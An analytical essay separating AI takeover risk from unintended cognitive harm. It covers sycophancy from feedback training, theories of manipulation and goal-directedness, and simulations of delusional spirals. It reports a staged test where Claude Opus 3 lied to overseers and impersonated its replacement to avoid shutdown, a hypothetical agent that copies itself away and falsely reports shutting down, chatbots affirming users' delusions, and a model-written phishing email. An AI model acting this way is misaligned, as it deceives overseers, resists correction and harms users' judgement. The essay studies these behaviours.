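# AI takeover and cognitive hazard: how information technologies change beliefs and reasoning without goals of their own

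## Two kinds of AI risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can endanger people by pursuing goals against their wishes, or by changing how they think without having goals of its own. The two dangers are easy to confuse because a system that sought control would have reason to influence how people think, and a chatbot that misleads someone can seem to do so on purpose.

In 2024 Meinke and colleagues gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 a goal and told it to defend that goal no matter what. They then showed it messages suggesting that its operators were about to shut it down and replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reprints part of the exchange that followed. A message from "management" asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server. The model reasoned in writing that admitting what it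 had done could lead them to find another way to shut it down, and then answered that it had no ability to copy itself. When the questions continued, it pretended to be the replacement. The researchers had staged the situation and told the model to defend the goal, so the episode is good evidence that a model can deceive its overseers but much weaker evidence that one would do so unprompted.

A chatbot described in Psychiatric Times (2025) agreed with its user that the government had him under surveillance and that his neighbours were spying on him. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that long conversations of this sort have led some people to believe that they had made scientific breakthroughs, uncovered conspiracies or acquired supernatural powers, and that a few of them ended up in hospital. Journalists call this "AI psychosis", which is not a psychiatric diagnosis, and the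 article reports only a handful of cases. The chatbots' behaviour in these cases can be explained without supposing that they had goals of their own, because their training had rewarded agreement.

### Takeover, cognitive hazard and misuse

Takeover risk is the risk that AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control that humans cannot take back. A goal here is an outcome that a system chooses its behaviour to bring about, so it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A system can acquire a bad goal without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned something other than what the researchers meant to teach it, but this did not show until conditions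 changed.

According to the report, the severe scenarios require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and have been deployed where they have the access and opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that AI systems still lacked the necessary capabilities but were gaining them. Experts disagree sharply. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. In July 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, took neither side. According to Rudaw, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and it found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The UN's announcement (2026) also included the panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with what the systems can do.

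Cognitive hazard is the risk that contact with a technology makes people's beliefs, values or reasoning worse, whether or not anything aims to cause that effect. Pamphlets, television channels and chatbots can all pose this risk. Misuse is harm done by people who use a system for their own ends, for example when a criminal has a model write fraudulent emails.

A hypothetical example shows how misuse, cognitive hazard and takeover can occur together. Suppose a political group sets an AI agent to run hundreds of friendly online accounts, which chat with voters for months and steer them towards a false story about an election. This is misuse. Many of the voters also get into the habit of asking the accounts about matters that don't interest the group, such as their health or a quarrel with a brother, and they become worse at judging these things alone. This is cognitive hazard, which nobody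 planned. The group then decides to stop, but it had ordered the agent to keep the campaign going whatever happened. The agent copies itself to servers the group does not control and reports that it has shut down. It is now pursuing a goal its owners have abandoned, and if they cannot regain control of it, a small takeover has occurred. Arresting everyone in the group would end the misuse, but it would not restore the voters' judgement or stop the agent.

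The boundary between the two kinds of risk is not always clear. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) separates active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Only the active kind is takeover in the sense defined here. The passive kind can result from cognitive hazard: if people who supervise AI systems lose the skill or the inclination to check them, they lose control even though no system has tried to take it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such society-wide effects highly speculative. This seems fair, because the evidence on lost skills concerns individuals.

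### How a chatbot learns to agree

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build an answer. The model contains a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. During pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it hasn't been specifically trained to be a helpful assistant.

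Developers supply that afterwards, in part by training the model on feedback so that it produces more of the answers that people rate highly. Human raters compare pairs of answers. No company can employ enough raters to judge every answer, so engineers usually train another model to predict the raters' preferences and score each answer. They then adjust the chatbot's weights to raise its scores.

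Even a slight bias among raters can distort the scores given to answers. A standard method assumes that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Suppose that raters see many pairs of equally accurate answers, one of which agrees with the user, and that they choose the agreeable one 60 times in 100. The scores that fit these choices differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4. Agreeing with the user then adds about 0.4 points to an answer's score, whether or not the user is right. A correction scores higher only if raters, who may not know the correct answer, favor its accuracy by more than 0.4 points. None of the raters asked for flattery, and most may never notice their slight preference for it.

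Researchers call the result sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this mechanism. It found that training on feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In mathematics and programming, developers can often remove the reward for pleasing the user by having a computer check the answer and rewarding the model only when it is right. They have no such check for a question like whether a man's neighbours are spying on him.

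Training on feedback creates an incentive for any behaviour that would raise the system's score, whether or not the system has learned that behaviour. A model may learn to agree simply as a pattern, much as it learns grammar. It may also, in principle, learn to pursue approval as a goal. The transcript of a single flattering conversation would look the same in either case.

A chatbot can distort someone's thinking by introducing errors as well as by sycophantically affirming existing ones. The philosopher Lucy Osler, whose work ScienceBlog summarises, imagines a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York. The chatbot adds a nonexistent museum, perhaps with a generated photograph of him there, and he acquires a false memory of visiting it. In a real case, Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in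 2021, had delusions of his own, which his chatbot companion affirmed and built on. Osler's interviewer at Nautilus described the contrast as AI hallucinating with us instead of at us. A fact-checker could in theory remove the imaginary museum, but Chail's case is harder because a chatbot can do damage by encouraging and elaborating on delusions without adding a false statement of its own.

### Persuasion and manipulation

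Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an example of each. In the first, GPT-4, which researchers had told to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, was talking to a participant who doubted that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. The model agreed that jet fuel burns at up to about 1,000 degrees Celsius and that steel melts at around 1,500, but pointed out that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees, so the girders did not have to melt for the towers to fall. The participant could check each step of this argument. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an AI-written profile of a researcher to write them an email that complimented a recent paper and offered a collaboration that did not exist, with a link to click. The email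 could work only on someone who did not understand what was happening.

The email is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. People disagree about whether manipulation also requires an intention. The report defines manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness or understanding, yet a page later it discusses "unintended manipulative effects" of products that developers have tuned to keep users engaged. Under the strict definition, a sycophantic chatbot with no goal cannot manipulate anyone, but the person who came to believe that the neighbours were spying is just as badly off. The concept of cognitive hazard avoids this difficulty because it is defined by the effect on the person, but applying it requires a standard for what counts as worse beliefs or reasoning.

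The natural standard for beliefs is accuracy, so the jet-fuel conversation was not a hazard even though it changed someone's mind. For reasoning, the standard is how well people can reach sound conclusions, including without the technology's help. Changes in values are harder to judge. Under the report's account of personal autonomy, the question is whether someone's values are authentically their own, but everyone takes values from parents, friends and books, and there is no test for how much of this influence is too much. Claims that a technology has corrupted people's values therefore need more caution than claims that it has given them false beliefs.

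### Where the vocabulary comes from

The nearest scholarly term is "information hazard," which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) as a risk from the spread of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." A draft had circulated two years earlier (Bostrom, 2009). Bostrom left out harm from false information because he considered much of that harm obvious. Many of his examples are information that a reader might use against others, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

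One part of Bostrom's catalogue, closer to the spying neighbours, covers information that does damage because people are not perfectly rational. In one experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin before they estimated the number of countries in Africa, and those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates. A true fact about the wheel had made their estimates worse, which Bostrom called a biasing hazard. An ideological hazard arises when an idea combines with a person's other ideas to bad effect, "even in the absence of any intention to harm". His example is Bob, who does whatever his scripture commands and then learns, correctly, that it commands him to drink sea water. Bostrom also suggested, without offering data, that one might compare television's overall effect to that of widespread recreational opiates.

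The same paper has a separate entry for "artificial intelligence hazard", which Bostrom tied to a system's own ingenuity and agency. He wrote that a superintelligent program confined to a text window might persuade someone to let it out. The 2011 typology therefore already listed the two dangers separately and included persuasion as a means of takeover.

Cognitive hazard is broader than Bostrom's term because it includes falsehoods, habits and dependence, the last two of which need not involve any particular piece of information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after some months of working with AI. The doctors had learned nothing false, but they had handed part of a mental task to an outside aid, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, and their own skill appears to have suffered.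 Cognitive hazard is also narrower in one respect, because it excludes information such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, which endangers the public without impairing the reader's judgement.

The word "cognitohazard", which often appears in the same discussions, comes from fiction. *Could AI-generated content be dangerous for our health?*, a newspaper column reprinted by Going International, credits it to SCP, a collaborative online writing project about a secret organisation that locks away paranormal objects. *Definition of "cognitohazard"*, a dictionary entry, labels the word "chiefly science fiction" and quotes an SCP story from January 2016. According to TV Tropes, a cognitohazard in those stories harms anyone who perceives it. It says one variety, the memetic agent, harms anyone who knows about it and often spreads as they pass the knowledge on. The idea predates the word, and the column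 traces it to David Langford's story "BLIT", in which terrorists use images that the human brain cannot safely process.

A few real examples exist. Bostrom mentions a Japanese cartoon whose flashing lights sent 685 children to hospital in 1997. But the fiction is a poor guide to chatbots and news feeds, where any harm is likely to build up over weeks of ordinary use and to vary greatly between people.

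"Cognitive hazard" has no agreed technical definition, and related terms are used inconsistently. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) covers risks that arise from the AI system's cognition, though it includes the decline of human cognition among the consequences. The OECD's *Concerns Over Generative AI's Impact on Human Cognitive Skills* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies possible mental decline as an "AI hazard", the monitor's term for plausible future harm rather than harm that has happened. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes threats to "cognitive and mental health" and uses "information hazards" for misinformation and factual error, whereas Bostrom used the term for risks from true information.

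Research on these hazards is hard to find and count because it has no common name. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on cognitive and mental health threats. A keyword search misses research that uses other names, so the true number is probably higher, but even ten times as many would be less than 1% of the papers. They say such papers are rare partly because a tester can see a violent image or a slur on the screen, while a decline in someone's judgement shows only across many conversations.

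The limited attention given to cognitive hazard does not prove that the danger is large. Propagandists and fraudsters have always tried to change minds, and an AI system that sought control might try too, so deliberate influence does not need a new category. Cognitive hazard needs its own category only if technologies can change beliefs and reasoning enough to matter without aiming to.

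## What counts as a goal, and whether manipulation needs one

Whether a technology can change people's minds without having that goal depends on what counts as a goal. Everyday speech is little help, because people will say that a thermostat wants the room warmer and that a news feed wants their attention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact criterion, intended to let researchers recognise agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing what to do in each situation) if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

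A firm that sets its price to make the most profit is an agent in this sense, because it would probably charge something else if it learned that its customers had come to care less about price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water as well as a plug made for the purpose, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. So an effect can be large and perfectly suited to some end without being anyone's goal.

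### Testing for a goal

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse heads right, its chance of finding cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. If an experimenter put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these chances would swap, and a mouse that is after cheese would learn to head left. It would also learn to head left if the cheese kept its original odds but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

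The change has to last, and the mouse needs a chance to learn about it. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, in secret, even a hungry mouse will go to the wrong square.

The same method can separate a goal from a means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice, but it may care where it ends up only because its position determines whether it gets cheese. To find out, the experimenter can break that connection, for instance by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese. Researchers could ask the same question about a feed that changes its users' opinions, since it might do so only because some opinions lead to more clicks.

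### From thermostats to chatbots

A thermostat reacts to temperature but does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, and the room would get colder. Designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

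A printed pamphlet is closer to the rock, since it does not react to anything. If a slogan that once won readers over began to repel them, the copies already in circulation would keep repelling them. The author might rewrite the slogan for the next edition, but slogans can also adapt without an author who understands readers. If printers reprint whatever sells, the slogans on sale will change as readers' tastes change, even if no printer has thought about why.

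Suppose a company retrains its feed's ranking model every night on that day's clicks. Furious posts have been drawing the most clicks, so the model puts them at the top. On Monday readers begin to tire of them and scroll past, but Monday's model keeps putting them at the top because its weights don't change until midnight. Tuesday's model, trained on Monday's clicks, moves them down. The feed and its retraining together adapted to the readers, although neither model did so on its own.

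The company can do some of the adapting too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a company may train, tune and replace models that each pursue only short-term clicks, and so drift towards whatever long-term influence on users is most profitable, even if nobody there knows what that influence is.

Designers can easily think they have removed this kind of influence when it is still there. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding a feed for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a model of the user that bases its predictions on the user's opinions before seeing any recommendations. Changing anyone's opinions would then seem not to increase the feed's reward. Kenton and colleagues showed that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. If the company built it from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions react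 to posts would change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The system would still be adapting to its own influence on people, which makes the influence goal-directed by Kenton and colleagues' test.

Kenton and colleagues say that a policy frozen after training is generally not an agent, but that the training process is one. Sycophancy in a chatbot with fixed weights fits this distinction. If raters began to mark flattery down, the next version of the chatbot would flatter less, but the current version would flatter as much as before.

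Language models complicate the verdict because they can learn from text that the effects of their actions have changed. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because one can tell them that their actions now have different consequences, and one can tell a chatbot the same thing. In the staged episode where Claude Opus 3 lied to its managers, it adjusted its answers to what it had read about its replacement while its weights stayed the same, so fixed weights do not rule out goals.

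A researcher could test whether a sycophantic chatbot pursues approval by having a user respond warmly to contradiction and coldly to flattery over a long conversation. A chatbot that pursued approval would start to contradict the user, even when the user was right, while one that merely had a habit of agreeing would keep agreeing. The user must not ask to be contradicted, because the chatbot might then only be following an instruction.

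In the case of the man who thought his neighbours were spying on him, even the training process may have had no goal that involved his beliefs. Training on feedback adapts a chatbot to what raters like. If agreeing with frightened people calmed them instead of feeding their fears, and raters liked the answers just as much, training would produce the same chatbot. His growing conviction would therefore be a side effect of training for something else. But if the company trains on ratings from its own users, and people who have delusions give higher ones, then encouraging the delusions would raise the score, and training could come to favour it as a means to that end.

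The question "does the chatbot have goals?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether "the chatbot" means the model alone, the model and its training, or the whole company. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method can classify the same thing differently when researchers include different variables. This is a limitation for anyone who wants a single verdict, but it makes people specify which system they mean.

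### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a looser standard, on which a system has a goal if it is useful to describe it as having one. As Biehl and Virgo summarise it in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), taking the intentional stance towards a system means ignoring its physical workings, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. The system counts as an agent if this gives better predictions than calculating from the laws of physics.

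By this standard, the sycophantic chatbot can reasonably be said to have a goal. Users can predict much of what it says by assuming that it wants to please them, but nobody can predict its next answer by working through its billions of weights. Even a thermostat might qualify, at least for someone who doesn't know how it is wired.

The approach's weakness is that a description can work well until conditions change. During training, "it wants the coin" would have predicted every move of the agent that learned to collect a coin from one fixed spot, but the description failed as soon as researchers moved the coin. Kenton and colleagues make a related criticism of one mathematical version of the stance, in which a system is an agent if an objective compactly summarises its behaviour. Because that version is based only on what the system actually does, the rock in the pipe may qualify as an agent.

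Biehl and Virgo set a stricter condition. It must be possible to consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs that it updates correctly on new evidence, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. The beliefs need not be true. The system's origin does not matter, so a frozen policy could qualify regardless of how it was trained. But the updating must be exact, which excludes systems that only approximate it. Biehl and Virgo do not claim that their assumptions are realistic for living things.

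The intentional stance is often good enough for short-term predictions of what a chatbot will say. The adaptation test is the better guide to takeover risk, because the worry there is that a system will find another route when people block the first.

### Four aspects of manipulation

A deployed chatbot may have no goals. Can it still manipulate anyone? Carroll and colleagues were interested in manipulation that a system's designers do not intend. They found that existing definitions of manipulation vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

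Researchers can look for an incentive to influence people by drawing a diagram with arrows from a system's decisions to the things they affect, and from those things to its reward in training. If a path runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. For example, the posts a feed chooses today affect the user's mood, which affects tomorrow's clicks. It also matters how long the system collects reward, because a feed can't get a user addicted with a single recommendation, but one that collects reward over months has the opportunity. A system with such an incentive may still have too little data or capacity to discover the rewarded behaviour, although in some training simulations systems do learn to act on the incentive.

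Carroll and colleagues define intent functionally, without any claim about consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A more precise version, which they take from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system performed the action, that it could have done something else, and that the action was at least as good as any alternative according to the system's own world model and objective. The last condition is hard to check because a language model's world model is implicit in its weights.

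Carroll and colleagues suggest that the adaptation test could help here, since a system that adapts to keep its influence over someone would seem to be planning. That inference holds only if the adapting happens inside the deployed system. The feed that is retrained nightly would keep its influence over readers whose tastes changed, without any model in the series having to plan.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires some covertness, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. They do not settle what the person must be unaware of, which could be the system's method, its training, or its existence.

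Judging whether a system has harmed people requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Their earlier selves are the wrong baseline, because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as learning from the news. How they would have developed without the system is a better baseline in principle, but someone has to decide what "without the system" means, since a person without one feed might have used a competitor's.

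The sycophantic chatbot scores differently on each axis. Its training contained an incentive to agree. We can't tell whether it had any intent without a test like the one with the contrary user. Its users know they are talking to a machine, but many may not know that approval shaped its answers. The harm to the man who feared his neighbours depends on how his suspicions would have developed if he had talked to nobody, or to a friend.

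Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but a definition without it also covers accidents. In their example, a system trying out random actions during training happens to do something covert and harmful that its objective rewards. Because it does this only once, calling it manipulative seems too strict.

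### Hidden influence and careless influence

Philosophers disagree about which of these features matters most. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion gives people reasons to weigh and coercion takes away their other options, but people usually know when either is happening.

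Manipulation need not involve a lie. Susser and colleagues think it is plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because the placement works through a bias that diners do not notice. They do not consider a nutrition label manipulative. They add that manipulation can be justified if it does enough good.

On this account, a sycophantic chatbot without intentions manipulates nobody, though its maker might. If a company knew that its chatbot flattered customers, and kept the flattery because they stayed longer and did not notice it, the company would meet most, and perhaps all, of the definition.

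In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be secret. He borrows the case of a father who does not want his daughter to go to New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she may see what he is doing. In an online version, a marketing expert who is about to turn 30 and has no plans for children notices more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works but starts to have doubts anyway.

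Klenk has another objection, which does not rely on such examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a buyer who sees through a car salesman's appeal to vanity has not been manipulated, even though the salesman did the same thing he would have done to a more gullible customer. Whether manipulation took place would then depend on the victim's alertness, and governments might conclude that they should educate victims instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues' answer to such cases is that the manipulator tried to hide the influence and failed. That works for the salesman but doesn't work well for the father, who may not be hiding anything.

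Klenk instead describes manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method used shows that person any reasons for it. The manipulator need not intend to mislead. A fraudster who poses as a parent's child in distress is after the parent's money and will use whatever method gets it. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he replaces "careless" with "indifferent" because manipulators often plan their methods with great care.

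The view still requires an aim to influence, which a frozen chatbot may lack. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lets a function take the place of an intention. A "watch next" suggestion has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not anyone planned its effect on them. Purely accidental influence still does not count as manipulation. He also describes a website owner who lets software test several page designs and automatically keep the one that sells most. If the winning design makes it hard to cancel a subscription, the owner has manipulated customers by not caring how the page got its results, even without meaning to trick anyone.

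A chatbot rewarded for approval during training fits this description well. Klenk treated generative AI that optimises for influence as a future possibility, but Carroll and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that training on feedback gives language models an incentive to win approval by any available means. Agreement survived training because raters liked it, not because it showed anyone a reason. Klenk suggests comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. A chatbot with that purpose would have asked the frightened man what he had seen and mentioned more ordinary explanations, but this one agreed with him. By this test the conversation was manipulative, but strictly because the agreement served to win his approval, with the false belief as a side effect.

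Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also separates being manipulated from manipulating. He argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that technology can be involved in such an injustice without being an agent. His main example is Othello, whose jealousy Iago provokes with lies. If Iago were a machine, Othello's state of mind would be no different. If Othello had come to the same false belief through a bad dream, the result would be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. Cognitive hazard is a wider category because it includes cases in which a technology, like the dream, produces a false belief without wronging anyone.

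### Whether too much becomes manipulation

The obvious objection to Klenk's view is that it makes nearly everything manipulative. Most shopkeepers, for example, do not choose their window displays to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts that a great many economic transactions would count, but he replies that "manipulative" should describe a kind of influence without condemning it. Parents of small children often use whatever works because the children cannot yet follow the reasons, and he suspects this is often permissible.

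This reply is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" less useful. If the word covers both a toddler's bedtime and a fraudulent email, another criterion is needed to tell which is a problem. Klenk himself has since written that a definition that made generative AI necessarily manipulative would not be helpful, and he lists this as an unsolved difficulty.

His own functional reading offers part of a solution, because companies reward models for different things. A model rewarded for checked proofs has to supply steps, which are reasons a reader can follow. Training on approval selects for answers that people approve of, whether or not they give such reasons. So generative AI as a whole does not have to count as manipulative, even if much of it does.

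The jet-fuel conversation, in which GPT-4 was following instructions to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, is a harder case. Suppose GPT-4 would have used flattery if flattery had worked better. Klenk discusses a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, and thinks there is still something manipulative about her. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 would be manipulative too, even though it left the participant better informed. Someone who cares about what happens to people's beliefs will find this odd, which is a good reason not to judge a technology's effects by whether it manipulates.

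Researchers who study AI systems have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the choice also matters in law because the EU's AI Act targets manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) keeps a form of intent, defining manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) leaves intent out and focuses on whether an output exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade someone's decision-making. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by its effects, so a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with all the relevant information and enough time to think.

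Tarsney's standard would cover the chatbot that agreed with the frightened man if its agreement led him to choices he would reject on reflection. It also seems to cover an honest mistake about a train time that makes someone miss an appointment. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) excludes such errors by requiring that the person's response benefit the system's objective, but it doesn't require intent.

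Secrecy has become somewhat less accepted as a requirement for manipulation. In response to Klenk, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats secrecy as a common feature of manipulation that is neither necessary nor sufficient. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often operates covertly".

### A scale of pressure towards influence

We can learn much more about a case by asking two questions than by deciding only whether it counts as manipulation. The first is what, if anything, pushed the technology towards influencing people. The second is what would adapt if people began to respond differently. The answers fall into four levels.

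| Level | What would adapt if people responded differently | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure towards influence | Nothing | A chatbot's chance error about a museum |
| Pressure from training or selection | Later versions, after retraining, redesign or reprinting | A feed that a company retrains nightly on clicks |
| Objective assigned by a user | The user's instructions, or the system's methods in carrying them out | GPT-4 when told to reduce belief in conspiracy theories |
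| Planning by the system itself | The system's own choice to influence people, while it is in use | An agent that decides to mislead its overseers so that they will not replace it |

The levels differ in how an influence responds to resistance. Suppose a regulator requires a warning beside misleading material. A pamphlet already in print can't regain any influence it loses to the warning. A feed may regain its influence over the following weeks, as retraining leads it to favor posts that people click on despite the warning. A propagandist using a chatbot can tell it to try a new approach the same afternoon. A system that plans for itself could change its approach mid-conversation without being told to.

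Some cases fall between levels. Claude Opus 3 was defending an assigned objective, but it came up with its lies itself. If a company notices that its chatbot flatters users and decides to keep the flattery, the case moves from selection towards an assigned objective, even though the chatbot has not changed.

Takeover risk in the full sense arises only at the last level, or when a system keeps pursuing an assigned objective after its owners have dropped it. Cognitive hazard can arise at any level. The scale measures pressure, not damage, so a chance error that reaches millions of people can do more harm than a plan that deceives one person.

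Placing a case on the scale requires knowing what instructions the system had and what its training rewarded. To show that the system plans, one must also see whether its behaviour changes when the effects of that behaviour change.

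## Mathematical models and training simulations

People outside an AI company seldom know exactly what its training rewarded. In a simulation, researchers choose the rewards themselves, so they can build a chatbot that has no aim of persuading anyone and test whether its users still come to believe something false.

### A chatbot that validates every message

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulated world they are safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. She is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which means that she changes her mind by exactly as much as the laws of probability say each piece of evidence warrants. Each round of the conversation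 has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which the simulation picks at random according to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts that bear on the question, like two headlines from the day's news.
3. It chooses what to tell her.
4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Each headline is weak evidence, pointing to the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one gives whatever answer will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, inventing a headline if neither real one will do. The chatbot is sycophantic in any given round with probability π. Based on earlier tests of leading models, Chandra and colleagues estimate that π is very roughly 50 to 70% for real chatbots.

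They stress that this chatbot has no goal of convincing the user that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. If she changes her mind, it starts supporting her new view. It does choose each message for its effect on her confidence, so by the adaptation test it has a goal that lasts for one message. But the results don't depend on this goal, because the best choice is always a headline that supports her current view, and a chatbot that supplied one by a fixed rule would produce the same conversations.

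A headline that suggests danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the user's odds on danger by 1.5. A headline that suggests safety divides them by 1.5. One headline suggesting danger takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. To be 99% sure, she needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, she passes 99% when the headlines suggesting danger outnumber those suggesting safety by twelve.

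Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), spirals were very rare, because only a long run of misleading headlines could cause one. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1.

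The spirals come from a feedback loop. Once a message has confirmed the user's opinion, she is more likely to state that opinion again, and the chatbot then confirms it again. At π = 1 the chatbot's messages contain no information about vaccines, so her final belief depends on which opinion she happened to state early on, and the half of users who become sure of the truth have no better grounds for their belief than the other half.

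To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood alone, the researchers also tested a chatbot that made claims at random instead of siding with the user. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot at every level of π. Random errors tend to cancel out because they don't depend on what the user thinks. Even if every message is random, the chance that messages favoring the wrong side ever outnumber the others by twelve within 100 rounds is a little under a quarter.

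### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing headlines. Chandra and colleagues simulated a version that could report only real headlines but could still choose which of the two to report. Fewer users spiralled, but the rate of spiralling still rose with π and was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1.

With the same numbers, a chatbot that always flatters the user can mislead her without lying. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both headlines point to safety, which happens 36% of the time. She therefore hears evidence of danger 64% of the time, although only 40% of headlines suggest it. When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears evidence of danger only if both headlines point that way, which happens 16% of the time. An undecided user hears evidence of danger 40% of the time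 on average, as she would from an impartial chatbot, so she tends to drift towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure of danger, most of what she hears supports it. If she starts undecided, hearing three more misleading headlines than accurate ones is enough to take her past that point.

The other remedy is to warn the user. An informed user knows how the chatbot chooses its messages but not how often it flatters (π), so she has to estimate π along with the safety of vaccines. If it agrees with her suspiciously often, she gives its messages less weight. Her spiral rate was much lower at every value of π, though it was still significantly above the impartial baseline from 0.1 to 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upwards because heavy flattery is easy to spot. A chatbot that flatters some of the time is more dangerous to a wary user, since she has good reason to keep listening to it.

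The two remedies do not combine well. An informed user with a truthful chatbot spiralled less often than a trusting user, but more often than an informed user whose chatbot could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths leave fewer statistical signs of flattery than invented claims do.

The remaining risk to an informed user is small, however. Bayesian updating implies that someone whose expectations about a source are right on average can't often be badly misled. Averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible, her chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 on a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases they found are small, but they cite a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

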